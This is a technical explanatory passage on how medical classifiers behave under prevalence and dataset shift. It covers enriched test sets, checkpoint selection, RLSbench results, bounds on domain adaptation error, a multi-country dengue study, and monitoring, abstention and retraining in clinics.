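A few hundred healthy people are enough to estimate accuracy but often too few to estimate precision. Suppose the network correctly clears 380 of 384 healthy people, a specificity of 99% with a confidence interval of about 97.4% to 99.6%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 1%, precision could be between about 26% and 69%. An enriched test set for a rare disease therefore still needs thousands of healthy people.

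In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) followed this approach for RARE25, a competition to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. Their test set had 3,232 images with such changes and 23,176 without, so 12% were positive. To imitate routine check-ups, they kept all the negative images and repeatedly drew enough positive ones to have one for every 100 negatives. They then measured precision at the cut-off where a network finds 90% of the positives.

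Precision depends heavily on the ratio. A network with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a precision of about 72% on the full test set but only 15% at 1:100. Jaspers and colleagues report that several of the 11 teams' methods separated the two kinds of image well overall, but that precision was low for most of them.

An enriched set can't show how common the disease is at the new site, or whether the patients in the set resemble the patients there. A specialist centre's records may again contain too many advanced cancers, and healthy volunteers may be easier to identify as disease-free than patients with other complaints. All the RARE25 images also came from the same model of endoscopy system, so the competition could not test a change of equipment.

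Running the network on consecutive patients without showing their doctors its answers can fill some of these gaps. *Application and performance of deep learning models for the automated diagnosis*, a review of networks that detect narrowing of the spinal canal in the neck, recommends this silent stage after testing on old records and before clinical use. When the condition is rare, the stage will include few positive cases, but it quickly shows how many alarms the network raises per day.

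### Choosing which version of a network to keep

A builder usually has many versions of a network, saved at different points in training or trained with different settings, and picks one using validation data. The metric used to pick can matter more than the training method. Yang and colleagues tested this in their comparison of algorithms for subgroup shift. Assuming the builder had no subgroup labels, they used various metrics to decide when to stop training and compared each result with the best possible one, which came from stopping when worst-group accuracy on the test data was highest. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy were lost on average with each metric.

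| Metric used to choose | Loss on six selected data sets | Loss on all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| AUC | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| Expected calibration error | not given | 17.9 |

Choosing a version by overall accuracy worked worst where the classes were very uneven. On the CheXpert X-rays, where one class is about nine times as common as the other, it lost 30.9 points, while choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 0.4. On pictures of cats and dogs in nearly equal numbers, the losses were 1.9 and 1.5 points, respectively. A version that neglects a rare class can still have high overall accuracy, but its worst-class accuracy will be low.

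Worst-class accuracy can't detect every weak subgroup. On CelebA, choosing models by this measure still led to a 5.0-point loss, probably because blond men are a small part of the blond class. Labelling the subgroups in a validation set would make it possible to measure accuracy on each one directly.

In these models, higher worst-group accuracy also came with lower worst-case precision. It is therefore safer to first discard the versions that miss the precision target at the lowest planned prevalence, then choose the remaining version with the best worst-class accuracy.

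Comparisons between methods also need a fair choice of cut-off. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), a new method seemed to beat the baseline's F1 score by 0.089 on diabetes data in which the disease was more common than in training. Both used a cut-off of 0.5. When the researchers instead chose the baseline's cut-off using the training population, the advantage disappeared. The new method had scored higher only because it labelled a different number of people as ill, which happened to suit the higher prevalence.

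## When the actual change differs from the planned one

A network can pass every test in its plan and still fail in use, because the tests cover only the changes its builder anticipated. The melanoma network from the last section had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 89% with camera A. If melanomas make up 5% to 25% of the photographs, as planned, it flags 15% to 31% of all photographs. The invented examples below show what a clinic would see if a different change occurred. Melanomas make up 10% of the photographs unless the table gives another figure.

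| What happens | Photographs flagged | Share of flagged that are melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| The plan holds | 19% | 48% |
| Melanomas rise to 40% | 43% | 85% |
| Melanomas are at an earlier stage, and sensitivity falls to 70% | 17% | 41% |
| Melanomas fall to 5%, and a new camera lowers specificity to 85% | 19% | 24% |
| 5% of photographs show another skin cancer, absent from training, and the network flags a fifth of them | 19% | 47% |

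Only the rise to 40% takes the share of flagged photographs outside the planned range. This rise hardly affects the network's accuracy, because the two recalls are almost equal. It matters more if the builder corrects the probabilities and keeps the estimated proportions within the planned range. Using 25% when the true share is 40% halves the estimated odds of melanoma, so a mole given a probability of 50% should have been given 67%.

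The earlier-stage melanomas are harder to detect. The network misses three times as many melanomas as before, but the share of photographs it flags falls by only 2 percentage points. A program that estimates class proportions from the flags would put melanoma at 7.5% of cases and lower the predicted probability of melanoma for every photograph, so the network would miss even more melanomas.

When the camera and the class proportions change together, their effects on the share of flagged photographs cancel out. In the last case, the photographs show a cancer that was absent from the training data. Softmax divides all the probability between melanoma and benign mole, so the network may assign a high probability to one of them even though neither is correct, and it labels four fifths of these cancers benign.

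### Mistaking a scanner change for a change in prevalence

The builder has to decide what caused a change in the scores before correcting for it. Roschewitz and colleagues correct for a new scanner by matching scores by rank, so the 90th-percentile score on the new scanner becomes the 90th-percentile score on the original. This returns the share of women flagged to its original level, which is right only if prevalence has stayed roughly the same. Estimating prevalence from unlabelled cases instead requires assuming that the scanner has not changed, though prevalence may have.

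The two corrections can be compared on the blood test whose readings average 0 for healthy people and 2 for diseased people. With a cut-off of 1 and a prevalence of 2%, the test flags 17% of people. This share rises to 32% either if prevalence rises to 24% or if the machine starts reading half a unit too high.

If prevalence has risen and the laboratory aligns the scores, sensitivity falls from 84% to about 60% during an outbreak. If instead the machine has drifted and the laboratory corrects for prevalence, its confusion-matrix estimate of prevalence is 24%. The correction then multiplies everyone's estimated odds of disease by about 15, even though prevalence has not changed. Misjudging specificity caused the same kind of error earlier, but a smaller one.

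*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) stresses that such cases raise the problem of identifiability, or whether the data can single out one explanation. Here the two causes produce slightly different distributions of readings, so a laboratory that knew the machine could only drift by a constant amount could tell them apart with enough readings. Without a restriction like this on how each class can change, the readings alone can't show which cause is responsible.

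Roschewitz and colleagues consider stable prevalence a reasonable assumption for screening programmes, where prevalence is usually known and similar across sites. If prevalence is known to differ, they suggest resampling the original cases to match the new prevalence before aligning the scores. If nobody knows why the scores changed, they advise against automatic correction. When prevalence was stable, alignment reduced the expected calibration error on a new scanner from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original scanner. Alignment cannot restore a model's lost ability to separate ill from healthy people, because it does not change the order of the scores.

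### RLSbench

In domain adaptation, a network trains on labelled data from one domain, the source, and unlabelled data from another, the target. Most benchmarks change the images between the two but hardly change the class proportions. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) varied both. They took 14 datasets of images, text and tables that already contained different domains, such as tissue slides from several hospitals, and resampled the target data to shift its class proportions by varying amounts. This gave 560 pairs of source and target data, on which they tested 13 adaptation methods by training over 30,000 models.

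They call this setting relaxed label shift. Class proportions can change freely, but the examples within each class can change only a little:

maximum over classes y of distance[p_source(x given y), p_target(x given y)] ≤ ε

When proportions changed little or not at all, adaptation often beat standard training. When they changed severely, nearly all the methods tended to fall below it on images. The methods work in different ways:

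- **DANN and CDANN** train the feature extractor so that a second network can't tell which domain an example came from.
- **FixMatch** trains on the network's own confident guesses for the unlabelled images.
- **BN-adapt** replaces the averages stored for batch normalisation with averages over the target images. If most of those images show one class, the new averages reflect that class as well as the new camera.

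The exception was Noisy Student, which also trains on guessed labels but keeps them fixed while it trains a new network. Three methods designed to handle changes in class proportions and images at the same time also often did worse than standard training when the proportions changed severely.

Garg and colleagues combined two simple fixes that work with almost any of these methods. The first balances the classes in both domains before each epoch, using the network's guesses as labels for the target data. After training, the second estimates the target proportions and applies the prior correction. They report that together the fixes often add 2 to 10 percentage points when proportions change greatly, and change results by less than half a point when proportions stay the same.

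The table gives accuracy averaged over all levels of change, from none to severe. Standard training received only the prior correction, because it uses no target data and most of the source data were already balanced.

| Method | 11 image collections, without fixes | With fixes | Satellite images, without fixes | With fixes | Tumour slides, without fixes | With fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
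| Standard training | 68.9% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 70.3% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| BN-adapt | 69.7% | 70.9% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| CDANN | 71.4% | 72.3% | 60.8% | 55.2% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| FixMatch | 73.4% | 74.1% | 68.4% | 66.7% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| Noisy Student | 69.7% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 68.0% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

The average gains are about a point or less, partly because the averages include many mild changes. On satellite images, the fixes lowered CDANN's accuracy by 5.6 points, and no adaptation method beat standard training with the prior correction. Balancing seems to have caused this drop, because the prior correction alone raised CDANN's accuracy to 61.9%. If the network's guesses are poor, using them to balance the classes may distort the real class mix.

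No method was best in every case, but on text, standard training with the prior correction did best overall, raising accuracy on a test for toxic comments from 86.8% to 89.1%. A builder can therefore start with that combination and add domain adaptation only if it improves results on labelled data from the new site.

The benchmark's definition is also hard to apply. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a small ε is difficult to verify from a limited sample. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) uses the same definition but expresses doubt that even CIFAR-10 and a later re-creation of it are similar enough. It instead simulates small changes by augmenting the test images.

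*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) studies a more specific departure from label shift, in which class proportions change differently across the values of another attribute. Suppose melanoma becomes more common in older patients and less common in younger ones, while its overall share stays the same. A single correction for the whole clinic would change nothing. In simulations of such changes, methods that account for the attribute outperformed EM and the confusion-matrix method. A builder who expects this can estimate the proportions separately for each age group.

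### Why aligned features can increase error

Theory helps explain the poor results of methods like DANN. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a lower bound on the combined error in two domains for any classifier with two classes that uses the same features in both:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × [d(Y_source, Y_target) − d(Z_source, Z_target)]²

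Here Y is the distribution of classes and Z is the distribution of features. The distance d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. With logarithms to base 2, d runs from 0 to 1. The bound applies when the class distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. If alignment makes the feature distributions identical, the distance between them is zero, and any difference in class proportions makes some error unavoidable.

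Suppose half the source patients are diseased but only 2% of the target patients are. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these proportions is about 0.256, so with perfectly aligned features the source and target error rates must add up to at least 12.8%.

A simpler argument gives a much higher minimum for the combined error in this case. If the features have the same distribution in the source and the target, the classifier must flag the same share of people, a, in both. Its error is then at least |a − 0.50| on the source and |a − 0.02| on the target, which add up to at least 48%. A classifier that is perfect on the source has to flag half the people in the screening programme, although only 2% are ill. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

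They also trained DANN to transfer between three digit datasets with different class proportions. In all four tests, target accuracy rose quickly and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, but the images also differed between datasets, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of class proportions.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that fully aligning features while minimising source error is a flawed goal when class proportions differ. It proposes matching the features within each class instead. One way to attempt this is to weight the source examples by the estimated target proportions before aligning. But in RLSbench, the weighted versions of DANN and CDANN were among the methods that often performed worse than standard training. Garg and colleagues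 suggest that the weights may have lost their effect during long training, as Byrd and Lipton found can happen.

### What recalibration can repair in dengue diagnosis

Real populations often differ in both prevalence and the patients within each class. In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, Lu, Li and Evans (2025) used collections of patient records from Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Malaysia. The share of patients with dengue ranged from 16% to 61% across the collections. They trained a model on each collection and tested it on the others. They mainly used logistic regression, which is simpler than a neural network, with age, white blood cell count and platelet count as inputs.

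Correcting the probabilities using the true prevalence in the test data improved the fit in 20 of 28 combinations of training and test data. But estimating prevalence from unlabelled patients was unreliable. The median estimate was about 28% too high for the confusion-matrix method, which sometimes gave impossible values, and 20% too high for EM. The plain average of the uncorrected probabilities had a median error of only 2%, but it was also far off for some collections. A health service that has recent laboratory-confirmed figures for its own patients would do better to use those.

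The difference in age caused a problem that no prevalence correction could fix, because such a correction doesn't change how the model ranks patients. A model trained on Thai children had an AUC of 0.547 on the Indonesian patients, who were aged 1 to 98, which is little better than chance.

Removing adults from the test data improved the ranking. When the age ranges were similar, every AUC was above 0.75, close to the range of 0.74 to 0.89 that models achieved on held-out patients from their own collections. Models trained on all ages also worked well on children. A clinic that treats adults therefore needs a model trained on data that include adults. If the training data had no adults, the clinic should use the model only for children.

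Adding inputs did not reliably help. Some models with up to 11 inputs, trained on Vietnamese children, had AUCs below 0.5 on patients from the Philippines and Malaysia, although the three-input model did not. Each extra input adds a measurement whose relation to the disease may differ at the new site.

### What monitoring can and cannot detect

Simple records of the inputs can help catch problems like the one with age. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend monitoring patients' characteristics alongside a network's scores. They also suggest using other networks to estimate properties such as breast density and image quality from the images. If two scanners at the same clinic are used on similar patients and the scores change on only one of them, that suggests a technical fault.

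They fit their correction separately for each scanner, so a software update on one does not affect the others. In simulations of gradual scanner replacements and a software update, they refitted the correction every week on the previous two weeks' cases, which kept sensitivity and specificity balanced. For use in practice, they suggest allowing a few days between detecting and correcting a change, so that someone can look for other causes.

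Even perfect monitoring of inputs and outputs would miss some failures. Zhao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the target error that, leaving out sampling error, has the form

target error ≤ source error + distance between the inputs + disagreement between the labelling rules

A builder can estimate the first two terms without target labels, but not the third. In the paper's example, source readings lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target readings lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. Moving both sets onto the range from 0 to 1 makes their distributions identical, with half of each positive. But high readings are now positive in the source and negative in the target, so a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target case wrong, and more unlabelled readings would not reveal the errors.

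A change in how pathologists define melanoma is a less extreme version of the same problem. Two changes can also cancel each other out in the distribution of scores, and images of a new disease can look too much like those of a known one to stand out. Garg and colleagues mention methods for detecting new classes under label shift, but these require the examples within the known classes to stay the same. Even then, identifying a class without distinctive images takes a doctor or a laboratory test.

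*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that domain adaptation can discard information needed for the label when it aligns features, and describes the resulting error as unobservable. For example, the features may look perfectly matched even though the network has lost the detail that distinguishes two diseases at the new site.

### Labelled samples, abstention and retraining

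A small labelled sample is enough to detect many of these failures, but some require far more labels than others. If a clinic labels 200 random moles and 10% are melanomas, it can estimate the melanoma network's specificity from about 180 benign moles, but its sensitivity from only about 20 melanomas. The standard errors are about 2 percentage points for specificity and 7 for sensitivity, so the clinic will probably detect a 10-point drop in specificity but could easily miss the same drop in sensitivity.

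The clinic also needs labels for moles that the network did not flag. Patients who test negative rarely have a biopsy, so routine records may show many false alarms and hardly any missed cancers. At 10% prevalence, about 1.2% of unflagged moles are melanomas if sensitivity is 90%, and 3.0% if it has fallen to 75%. The clinic needs about 400 labelled moles from the unflagged group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Following patients for later diagnoses may be cheaper than extra biopsies, but it takes longer.

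Labels from the new site also help choose between versions of a network. In RLSbench, stopping training based on target accuracy instead of source accuracy raised results by about 2 points on image data and 8 points on tabular data. These gains are somewhat overstated, because RLSbench used the same target labels to choose the stopping point and to evaluate it.

Another safeguard is abstention, in which the network refers uncertain cases to a person. This works only if the network has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. Suppose the blood test is calibrated for equal class proportions and refers anyone whose probability of disease is between 20% and 80%. It refers 33% of healthy people and confidently misdiagnoses another 5% with the disease. If the machine then reads 2 units too high, the test still refers 33% of healthy people but confidently misdiagnoses 62%.

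The number of healthy people referred would give no warning, but the rise in positive results would, so a builder should combine abstention with monitoring. Referral also takes staff time, so if a change makes many more cases uncertain, the clinic needs either enough doctors to read them or a limit beyond which it stops using the network.

If the network can no longer separate the classes, the builder needs to retrain it on labelled examples from the new conditions, because adjusting its cut-off is not enough. The local dengue models show that this can work when a transferred model fails. But retraining takes time, and the new network has to pass the original tests, including those for sites where the old one worked well. In medicine, regulators may also have to approve the update. Roschewitz and colleagues note that some regulators let developers agree on a procedure for changes in advance,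 with human oversight. Until the replacement passes, the clinic can return to having doctors read every image if it has kept enough trained staff.
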